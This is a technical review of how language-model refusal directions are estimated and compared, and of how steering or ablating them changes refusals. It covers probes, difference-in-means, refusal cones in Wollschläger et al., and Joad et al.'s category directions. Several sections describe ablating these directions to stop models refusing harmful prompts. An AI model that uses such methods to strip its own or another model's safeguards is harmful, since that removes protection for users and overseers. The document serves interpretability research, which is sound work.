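| Trained vector | Effect on the output | The output is most sensitive along $\delta$ |

The discriminant also has the same direction as $\delta$ if $\delta$ lies along a principal axis of $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ then changes only the length of $\delta$. Otherwise, if the largest variance along any axis is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine between $\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ can be as low as $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.20 for $\kappa = 100$. A low cosine between a probe and the difference in means is therefore weak evidence that a model has two separate refusal mechanisms.

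### An example in two dimensions

Suppose $\delta = (1, 0)$, so refusal changes only the first coordinate. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. This could happen if the length of the prompt affected both coordinates. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The discriminant weights the second coordinate almost as heavily as the first, although the group means differ only in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the noise they share. This leaves the gap between the means at 1 but reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19.

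For normally distributed groups, the AUROC along a direction is $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2}s)$, where $g$ is the gap between the projected means, $s$ is the standard deviation within each group and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Direction | Cosine with $\delta$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
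| First component of pooled activations | (1, 0.87) | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| First component of paired differences, mean removed | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.64 |

(The last row assumes that partners' noise is independent.)

The discriminant and the first component of the pooled activations have almost the same cosine with the difference-in-means direction $\delta$, but the discriminant separates the groups far better than $\delta$ does, and the first component far worse. They lie on opposite sides of $\delta$, and their cosine with each other is only 0.12. Reporting only each estimator's cosine with $\delta$ would hide this, so a comparison of several estimators should give the cosine for every pair.

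### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter from a pattern. A pattern $a$ describes how a signal $s$ shows up in the measurements:

$$x = a\,s + \text{noise}$$

A filter $w$ goes the other way and estimates the signal from the measurements:

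$$\hat s = w^{\top}x$$

In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are equal in size. Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it. In another example, the best classifier gives a channel with no signal twice the weight of the channel that has it, which raises the correlation with the labels from 0.83 to 0.92.

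A probe's weight vector is a filter, while difference-in-means is a pattern. To convert a filter into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues' method multiplies it by the covariance of the measurements. For two groups of equal size, that covariance is $\Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^{\top}$, so the discriminant gives

$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^{\top}\right)\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + \tfrac14\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right)\delta$$

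The factor in brackets is a number, so the discriminant's pattern is a multiple of the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example, the conversion turns (1, −0.9) into (0.44, 0), which has the same direction as $\delta$.

Trained probes in real models behave much as this predicts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 probes on two language models to distinguish activations that precede success on a task from those that precede failure. The median cosine between the probes' patterns and the differences in means was 0.99. Between the probes' weight vectors and their patterns, it was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes didn't concern refusal, but anyone who trains a refusal probe can convert its weights to a pattern in the same way. This would show whether a low cosine with difference-in-means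 comes from the covariance or from something else.

Converting a probe into a pattern doesn't remove confounds. In the earlier example, the group means differed by 2 units in refusal, 2 in harm and 1 in topic, and difference-in-means had a cosine of 0.67 with refusal. Suppose the three components vary independently within each group, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The discriminant divides each difference by its variance, giving 2, 2 and 0.25, which raises the cosine with refusal to 0.70. It shrinks the topic component because topic varies a lot within each group, but it leaves harm unchanged. If harm varied less than refusal within the groups, the discriminant would give harm the larger weight. A probe can therefore contain less of some confounds and more of others than difference-in-means does.

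### How penalties and small samples move a probe

Difference-in-means estimates one number per dimension. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the linear discriminant also needs a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, which refusal researchers often have to estimate from only a few hundred prompts.

With 128 prompts per group, as in the 2024 recipe, the activations vary around their group means in at most 254 dimensions. In the other 3,842 dimensions or more, the sample shows no variation within the groups. $\Sigma$ then has no inverse, so researchers usually add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal:

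$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

Increasing $\lambda$ makes the spread look more equal in all directions, so the covariance matters less and the result moves closer to $\delta$. In the two-dimensional example, $\lambda = 1$ gives the direction (1, −0.45), which has a cosine of 0.91 with $\delta$ and an AUROC of 0.87.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains that, as $\lambda$ approaches zero in a small sample, the result is the part of $\delta$ outside the dimensions in which the sample varies within each group, rather than the true discriminant. Each group then projects onto a single point, so the training prompts separate perfectly. New prompts will also vary outside those dimensions, so the perfect separation is due to having too few training prompts.

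The effect of a given $\lambda$ can also differ between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured an average within-group variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would therefore add 100 times the average variance in LLaMA but less than a thousandth of it in Gemma. The same code could produce a direction close to difference-in-means in LLaMA and one close to an unregularised discriminant in Gemma. The study avoids this by expressing $\lambda$ as a multiple of the average variance.

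Logistic regression can give a similar range of directions. If all the weights start at zero, the probe first assigns every prompt a probability of one half, and with groups of equal size the gradient of the average loss is $-\delta/4$. The first training step therefore moves the weights exactly along $\delta$. A probe that stops early or strongly penalizes large weights stays near the difference-in-means direction. With fewer prompts than dimensions and almost no penalty, the probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the closest members of the two groups. The term "logistic regression direction" therefore leaves much of the estimator unspecified unless the penalty and training procedure are also given.

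Many pipelines divide each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation before training, which also changes the direction a probe finds. A heavily penalised probe then points along the difference in means of the rescaled activations. Converting its weights back to the original units divides each entry of $\delta$ by that coordinate's variance. The result is a discriminant that ignores correlations between coordinates.

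All this makes probes less repeatable than differences in means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine similarity was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the differences in means. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their examples, so probes trained on separate samples would probably agree less.

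### Separation scores that rise and fall together

Braun also used his 36 behaviour datasets to test how well three estimators separate the two groups in each contrast. For each dataset, he computed directions by difference-in-means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. He measured separation along each direction as the gap between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

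Datasets that separated well along the logistic regression direction also tended to separate well along the difference-in-means direction and along the discriminant. The correlation between difference-in-means and the discriminant wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising because $\delta$ is part of the discriminant's formula, but the discriminant's scores may partly reflect overfitting. Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations that he used to fit the directions, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. He also saw no overlap along the discriminant, even in the datasets that were hardest to steer, which is consistent with overfitting.

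Correlated scores also don't imply similar directions. If $\delta$ in the two-dimensional example were twice as long, the AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.92 along difference-in-means and from 0.95 to more than 0.99 along the discriminant, but the cosine between the two directions would stay at 0.74. Braun's result suggests that some behaviours are easier to separate than others with several estimators, but it is compatible with a wide range of angles between the estimators' directions.

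### Recovering a constant shift

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which vector best turns activations from one side of a contrast into activations from the other. They start with an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector:

$$h_{+,i} = h_{-,i} + v^*$$

Averaging the paired differences recovers $v^*$ exactly. Principal component analysis of the differences normally subtracts their mean first, which here removes the whole signal. On the pooled activations, it finds the direction that varies most, which may reflect the topic of the prompts. A classifier may find roughly the right direction, but its training does not ensure that the vector has the right length.

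They then drop the assumption of a constant shift and look for the $v$ that minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$$

The mean difference, $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, minimises the squared error because the mean does so for any set of vectors. This holds even if errors in some directions count more than errors in others. But the theorem concerns matching activations, and the vector that best matches activations may not be the one that best changes the model's replies.

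The failure of principal components depends on subtracting the mean. If $D$ stands for the paired differences, then

$$\mathbb{E}[DD^{\top}] = \delta\delta^{\top} + \operatorname{Cov}(D)$$

If a researcher doesn't subtract the mean difference, they are analysing the left-hand side, so a large $\delta$ will dominate the first component. Reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs has the same effect, because it makes the average difference zero without changing $DD^{\top}$. In either case, the sign of the resulting direction is arbitrary, and the researcher has to use the labels to determine which end is refusal. The vectors that two papers report as "the first principal component of the differences" may therefore be quite different.

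Im and Li tested the estimators on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions and steering at the same layer each time. They chose the steering strength for each estimator on validation questions. For refusal, the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour was:

| Estimator | Steered towards refusal | Steered away from refusal | Difference |
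|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 87.5% | 23.3% | 64.3 points |
| Classifier | 79.2% | 48.7% | 30.5 points |
| First component of paired differences | 64.5% | 63.0% | 1.4 points |
| First component of pooled activations | 64.9% | 63.7% | 1.3 points |

The principal component directions had almost no effect, perhaps partly because of the multiple-choice format. The letter that stands for refusal should vary between questions, so each paired difference also includes the difference between A and B, with a sign that varies too. Averaging cancels out this letter difference, but it is still a major source of variance, so principal component analysis may return a direction for the letter instead of refusal. Principal components could do better in a contrast without answer letters.

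The classifier's disadvantage relative to the mean difference may partly reflect weaker steering rather than a different direction. Im and Li note that, for one of the behaviours, the two directions were similar but the classifier's vector was much shorter, and they tried multipliers only up to 3.

Their results for free-form answers were more mixed. They had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10 and measured the effect as the difference in ratings between steering towards a behaviour and away from it. The mean difference had the largest effect for four of the seven behaviours, and the classifier had the largest for the other three. For corrigibility, the classifier's effect was 7.6 points and the mean difference's was 2.3. For refusal, the largest effect was the mean difference's, at only 0.4 points, so we can't conclude much about any of the estimators from that result.

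Im and Li also looked separately at multiple-choice questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the answer showing the behaviour. On these questions, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of the refusing answer by 34 points, while steering with the classifier raised it by 3. They point out that the mean difference describes how to move activations from the negative side to the positive side, so it isn't guaranteed to work on activations already on the positive side. This drop is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 87.5 per cent unless such questions were a minority or the two measurements used different strengths.

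### Reading and steering along one family of directions

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* made a fairer comparison by varying $\lambda$ to move gradually from the discriminant to difference-in-means. It measured AUROC and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different developers. It compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that none would appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more.

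In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to difference-in-means than the direction that best separated the groups. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the family of directions had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger steering effect than difference-in-means itself. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the study matched the texts it used for steering to those it used for reading.

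The two-dimensional example suggests why a good filter can steer badly. Adding $\delta$ moves the mean of the answered requests onto the mean of the refused ones. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second coordinate by 0.9, although refusal doesn't affect that coordinate. Because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together, the shifted mean is about 2.1 standard deviations from the refused mean, accounting for their correlation. Later layers would receive an activation unlike most of those from ordinary refused requests.

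*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also found that difference-in-means steered better overall than the discriminant, and suggests that estimating the covariance reliably takes many more samples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports steady improvement on Waterbirds, an image benchmark, when moving from the filter towards the pattern, and recommends the pattern for specifying a concept. These results support difference-in-means as a default for steering, but they don't show that it describes refusal more accurately.

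### Measured agreement for refusal

Few experiments directly compare estimators of the refusal direction. In an informal experiment on refusals of harmful requests, cosine similarities between difference-in-means and probe directions were as low as 0.3, and probes trained from different random seeds also disagreed. The experimenter later attributed the disagreement between seeds largely to the original contrast set, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity.

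When the sample is small, a linear probe's direction can depend on the random seed. Each training step changes the probe's weights by a combination of the training activations, so with 120 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the starting weights stay unchanged along at least 3,976 dimensions unless a penalty shrinks them. If the starting weights are random, this unchanged part differs between seeds. It doesn't affect predictions on the training prompts, so training accuracy doesn't reflect it. If it were as long as the learned part, two probes with identical learned parts would have a cosine of about 0.5. Starting from zero would remove this problem. Both the variation between seeds and the low cosines with difference-in-means are worth rechecking on a larger and more varied contrast set.

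*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives more detail, though for a different kind of refusal. It compares 147 replies in which Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer a factual question with 402 in which it answered wrongly. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, so the study also ran the comparison on those questions alone. Its estimators were difference-in-means, a logistic regression probe, one direction from a sparse autoencoder, and a vector trained to make the usual refusal openings more likely.

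| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means and probe, all questions | 0.46 |
| Difference-in-means and probe, recent events only | 0.36 |
| Probe from all questions and probe from recent events only | 0.33 |
| Probe from all questions and autoencoder direction | 0.16 |
| Probe from recent events only and autoencoder direction | 0.25 |
| Trained vector and probe from recent events only | 0.22 |
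| Trained vector and difference-in-means | 0.25 |
| Trained vector and autoencoder direction | 0.64 |

The study attributes the gap between difference-in-means and the probe to the covariance. The wrong answers vary widely along an axis close to the difference in means, and the probe's direction is tilted away from that axis, which separates the individual questions better. The two directions also promote different words, sharing only one of their ten highest-scoring tokens. Difference-in-means promotes words such as "current" and "present" along with the refusal opening.

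Changing the questions changed the probe's direction more than changing the estimator did. The probe trained on all questions and the probe trained on questions about recent events had a cosine similarity of 0.33, even though both used the same 147 refusals and differed only in the wrong answers they were compared with. The estimator also mattered, since difference-in-means and the probe had a cosine similarity of 0.46 on the full set of questions.

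Some of the low cosines also have causes other than the estimators. The probe used only the 16 largest principal components of the activations, and no vector in that reduced space could have a cosine above 0.37 with the autoencoder direction. The probe also used activations from after the model's final normalisation step, a rescaling that precedes the output, while the autoencoder and the trained vector used activations from before it. A second probe, trained on activations from before this step, had a cosine of only 0.49 with the original, although the two probes classified the questions almost equally well (88.9 and 89.4 per cent). The autoencoder came from the version of the model without chat training and reproduced only about half of the variance in these activations.

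Nearly perpendicular vectors can still carry much the same information. The autoencoder and probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16, but they separated refusals from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.895 and 0.944, respectively.

The three vectors differed mainly in how strongly they had to be added to take effect. The study added each one to the activations for questions the model had answered wrongly, and counted how often the reply then began with a typical refusal opening. With the vectors scaled to 30 per cent of the activations' usual length, the rate was 35 per cent for the probe, 91 per cent for the autoencoder direction and 100 per cent for the trained vector. At about 90 per cent of that length, the probe reached 92 per cent and the other two reached 100. The trained vector had an advantage because it was optimised to produce these openings. At the higher strength, a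 judge model classed about 30 per cent of the complete replies as refusals for each vector.

The vectors may have similar effects because the output responds mainly to a single direction, and each vector works through its component along that direction. If that direction were the autoencoder's, the probe direction used for steering would need four times the strength, because the cosine between the two was 0.25. It needed about twice the strength, so the rest of the probe's vector must also contribute to the refusal openings. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* leaves open whether any of this applies to refusals of harmful requests. Son and colleagues found that knowledge and safety refusals are similar, which makes some carry-over plausible. But they used only one estimator, and the covariance that separates a probe from difference-in-means could be quite different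 for harmful requests.

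## If different directions all change refusal, which one is the feature?

Vectors with low cosine similarity to one another can all produce refusals, as the probe, autoencoder and trained vectors did in Qwen3-1.7B. Researchers often take a vector's effect on refusal as evidence that they have found the model's refusal feature, the direction that represents refusal in the model and that later layers use to produce it. Either some of these vectors cause refusals without being that feature, or refusal involves more than one direction.

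### Steering along 11 directions

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of their 11 directions for different kinds of refusal. Their test set had 50 prompts from each of four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. The unsteered model therefore refuses half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. They used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

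They conclude that steering works like a single control knob: more strength means more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, whichever direction they use. Their main results come from a strength at which Gemma-2 9B refuses almost everything. Any vector that does this gets the same score, so the results at lower strengths are more informative:

| Strength | Directions | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
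|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Seven safety | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| 30 | Four non-safety | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | Seven safety | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| 60 | Four non-safety | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | Seven safety | 100% | 98–100% |
| 100 | Four non-safety | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At a given strength, the non-safety directions cause less over-refusal, mostly because they need more strength to have the same effect. The direction for humanizing requests produced refusal rates of 100 and 66 per cent at strength 60, and the direction for help with crimes produced 98 and 66 per cent at strength 30. So the directions seem to share roughly the same trade-off in Gemma.

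The directions' effects varied more in the other two models. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left the two rates about where they started, at 50 and 47 per cent, while the other ten directions raised both to at least 90 per cent.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues sorted the replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, all seven safety directions mainly produced safety reasons. Three of the non-safety directions mainly produced claims that the model couldn't help, and the direction for incomplete requests made the model say that it didn't understand. The pattern was less consistent in other models. In both Llama-3 8B and Qwen-7B, for example, the humanizing direction most often produced safety reasons.

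### Why steering hides differences that ablation shows

Suppose later layers read refusal along a unit vector $f$, and a researcher has measured a unit vector $v$ whose cosine with $f$ is $c$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the refusal reading by

$$f^{\top}(\alpha v) = \alpha c$$

The researcher can make up for a low cosine by raising $\alpha$, as long as the model tolerates that much steering.

Ablation has no strength to raise. If the activation's only relevant component is $s f$, removing $v$ leaves a reading of

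$$f^{\top}(I - vv^{\top})\,s f = s(1 - c^2)$$

Ablating an estimated direction leaves 19 per cent of the signal if its cosine with the true direction is 0.9, 51 per cent if it is 0.7, and 94 per cent if it is 0.25. A poor estimate can therefore pass a steering test but fail an ablation test.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If any one of several internal signals can trigger a refusal, raising one is enough, but removing one leaves the others in place. Ablation can also understate a signal's normal role, because some refusal features may stay inactive until others are suppressed.

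### Ablating the same directions

When Joad and colleagues ablated the 11 directions one at a time in Gemma, most ablations changed fewer than 2 per cent of the model's refusals of 227 prompts. Ablating the direction for help with crimes had the largest effect, changing 14 per cent. Yet adding any of the 11 had made Gemma refuse nearly everything.

The choice of prompts had a large effect. The ordinary WildGuardMix safety direction changed 2 per cent of the refusals, but a direction from a hand-picked sample of 32 prompts per group from the same collection changed 76 per cent. Random samples from WildGuardMix give directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and the hand-picked prompts probably differ systematically from the rest.

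Directions built from all 11 categories changed more refusals than most single-category directions. Averaged over five samples, they changed 46 per cent of refusals in Gemma, 38 per cent in Llama and 35 per cent in Qwen. The paper's main table lists 70 to 87 per cent for the mixed direction, but in its detailed results those figures are listed for directions built from other selections of prompts.

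In another experiment, Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction and tested each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had refused. Gemma still refused 0 to 15 per cent of the prompts in each safety category and 34 to 45 per cent in each non-safety category. In the non-safety categories, Llama refused 11 to 49 per cent and Qwen 15 to 47 per cent, but these figures are harder to interpret because nobody had first checked that those models refused the same prompts.

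Joad and colleagues take the remaining refusals as evidence of additional components that the safety direction doesn't capture. Some of these requests may instead be impossible to answer. For example, a model can't transcribe a missing recording, however little it tends to refuse. WildGuard also counts some requests for clarification as refusals. A fairer test would use requests that the model refuses for non-safety reasons but could answer.

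Over half of Gemma's non-safety refusals depended on a safety direction, which suggests that safety and non-safety refusals share some mechanism. However, in the 227-prompt test, the hand-picked direction changed 96 per cent of the safety refusals but only 25 per cent of the non-safety ones, so how much they share depends heavily on the test prompts.

### Three readings

At least three accounts of refusal are compatible with many directions that all affect it:

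| Reading | Cosines between measured directions | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, measured with error | Approach 1 as the measurement improves | Works in proportion to the cosine with the true direction | The best estimate removes nearly all refusals |
| A cone of directions | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Works throughout the cone | Works throughout the cone |
| A shared core with category-specific parts | Higher between related categories | The core affects whether the model refuses, and the other parts affect how | Removing the core affects every category |

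### One direction measured with error

On this reading, each measured direction is the true direction plus an error. The error can't be mainly sampling noise, because repeated samples of one category give nearly the same direction. It would have to come from systematic differences between the groups of prompts, such as their topics or sources.

Under this reading, we can roughly predict how much of the refusal signal ablation would leave. The average cosine between the 11 directions is about 0.55. If their errors are all perpendicular to one another, each direction has a cosine of about 0.74 with the true one, and the average of all 11 has a cosine of about 0.96. Ablating a single direction would then leave 45 per cent of the refusal signal, and ablating the average would leave 7 per cent. As predicted, mixed directions worked better than most single ones, but they still left more than half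 of the refusals in all three models.

The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from tracing what happens after steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three refusal vectors at the same layer of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B. One was a difference in means, and the other two were trained on example replies. Their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42.

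For each vector, about a tenth of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce at least 85 per cent of the steering effect. These small sets of connections, called circuits, overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more across vectors, and a circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10 per cent of the effect.

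This is good evidence that different vectors can work through the same later computation. We should expect some overlap, though, because all three vectors lead to similar replies and the model needs some of the same connections to write them. Comparing these circuits with one for an unrelated steering vector would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal. The model could still have either one refusal direction upstream or several that feed into the same later computation.

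### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal occupies a whole region of activation space. They train each vector to meet two conditions instead of computing it from a contrast set. Adding more of the vector must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must stop the model refusing harmful prompts while barely changing its replies to harmless ones.

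They then look for perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination with non-negative weights also meets the conditions:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone. A subspace would also allow negative weights, so it would contain the opposite of every refusal direction, and adding one of these opposites should make refusal less likely.

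Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each cone by ablating 256 vectors drawn from it at random. The weakest vectors became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models, and Gemma-2 2B seemed to support only four dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 models, nearly all the vectors could still induce refusals when added, even in cones where many failed under ablation.

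The steering results would look much the same if later layers read only one direction, $f$. If $f$ ran through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, each orthogonal basis vector $b_i$ would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with $f$. Adding any $b_i$ would therefore increase the component along $f$ that those layers read as refusal.

Ablation is stronger evidence, because removing one $b_i$ should leave 80 per cent of a reading along $f$. But that calculation assumes that the activation has no other component along $b_i$, and training can exploit one if it exists. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along $f$ and a component of 5, the same for every prompt, along a perpendicular direction $m$. Let $v = 0.2f + 0.98m$. Then $v^{\top}x = 5.1$, and ablating $v$ lowers the reading along $f$ by $0.2 \times 5.1 = 1.02$, which removes the whole refusal signal even though $v$ has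 a cosine of only 0.2 with $f$. The condition on harmless replies makes such solutions less likely, because ablating $v$ also removes most of the component along $m$, but it doesn't exclude them if later layers make little use of $m$.

Wollschläger and colleagues recognise that perpendicular vectors can belong to the same mechanism. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore define a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if ablating either leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer $l$ considered:

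$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{ablate } \mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{ablate } \lambda}, \mu\big)$$

They penalised departures from this condition during training and found several directions that barely influence one another but still affect refusal more than random vectors do. In Gemma-2 2B, each extra direction they ablated reduced refusals further, and ablating four together had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

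This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. It isn't conclusive, because two directions can leave each other unchanged and still both affect a third quantity that determines refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they had generated by steering and ablating with the difference in means. They note that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. Some of the directions may also have little effect on refusal for ordinary prompts, since training finds vectors that can affect refusal whether or not they normally do.

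### A shared core with category-specific parts

Joad and colleagues explain their results by proposing that all categories of refusal share a core, while other parts are specific to particular categories. As evidence, they used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to measure, for each category, how much more often each latent (one entry in the autoencoder's dictionary) was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones.

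They averaged the directions of the ten latents with the largest difference and steered with the result. In Gemma, steering at the highest strength raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to between 71 and 100 per cent, depending on the category. Steering with randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

To measure how much the categories share, they listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each one. They report that almost 900 latents appear in all 11 lists at each of the three layers they examined. This can't be right, because by their own pairwise counts, two of the lists at layer 20 share only 767 latents. That is still far more than the about 61 that two random lists would share.

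The length of the lists may inflate the overlap. A sparse autoencoder activates few of its latents at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may be more active for refused prompts. The rest of each list would then be filled with latents that show no difference, and software that breaks ties by index would add the same ones to every list. The overlap among the ten latents used for steering would be a better measure.

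The measured cosines also rule out the simplest version of this account, in which each direction is the core plus a part of its own that is perpendicular to everything else. In that version, the cosine between two directions is the product of their cosines with the core. The XSTest direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for help with crimes, so its cosine with the core must be at least 0.72. By the same reasoning, the direction for incomplete requests must have a cosine of at least 0.69 with the core. The XSTest and incomplete-request directions should then have a cosine of at least 0.49 with each other, but the measured value is −0.06. Some categories must therefore also share parts that others lack, which could reflect kinds of refusal or the sources of the prompts.

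*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a similar mixture within a single direction. It decomposed the direction for declining factual questions into several features that accompany refusals, and attributed the direction's causal effect to the feature that produces the usual opening word. Because the study measured that effect by the opening word, other features might matter more for the rest of the reply.

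Of the three readings, a shared core with group-specific parts fits Joad and colleagues' results best. It is also compatible with a cone, because a cone describes which vectors can change refusal, while the core describes what the directions from ordinary prompts have in common. A useful experiment would remove the shared component from each of the 11 directions and steer with what remains. If there is only one refusal direction, the remainders should have no specific effect on refusal. If there is a shared core, they should mainly change the reasons the model gives. If there is a cone with several mechanisms, some of them should still change whether the model refuses.

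### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that outputs can't determine a unique steering vector. A quantity is non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same observations. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the output scores $o$ change approximately linearly:

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha J(x)\,v$$

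Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each entry of the activation. If later layers ignore a vector $v_0$, then $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$ and

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v$$

Steering with $v + v_0$ therefore has the same effect as steering with $v$, to first order. The same is true if we add any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

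The algebra is correct, but $J$ depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if later layers ignore their difference on every prompt, and far fewer directions may meet this condition than are ignored on one prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the ignored space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find that they vary in only 57 to 63 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. But they acknowledge that they haven't shown these to be the same directions that later layers respond to. One activation from each of 200 prompts also can't reveal more than 199 dimensions of variation.

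For refusal, a simpler version of the argument avoids this problem. A test usually reduces the output to one number, such as the log-odds of a refusal. To first order, steering changes that number by $\alpha\, g^{\top}v$, where $g$ is the number's gradient with respect to the activation. A test on $n$ prompts therefore constrains $v$ in at most $n$ dimensions, so 200 prompts would leave at least 3,896 of 4,096 dimensions undetermined, whatever the rank of $J$. This argument applies only to small interventions, so it doesn't cover steering that makes a model refuse everything.

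### Do the experiments support it?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They scored the outputs with classifiers and compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

One experiment compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while the effect sizes were at most about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the outputs they produced differed by only 0.19.

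A small difference between two steered models is hard to interpret without knowing how much steering changed either of them. If both vectors were weak, the models' outputs would be similar whatever the vectors' directions. That would be the natural explanation if two vectors point in roughly opposite directions but seem to have the same effect. The five traits also did not include refusal, which may respond to steering much more sharply than politeness does.

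Another experiment added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the steering vector. The average effect size with ten random vectors was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the steering vector was an unscaled difference in means, so how much each addition changed its direction depends on its length. If its length was 10, the new vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, and similar outputs would be unsurprising.

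The results were less consistent elsewhere. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random vectors per trait, the average effect size exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. It reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in a test of different prompt types. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so more variance would normally make $d$ smaller.

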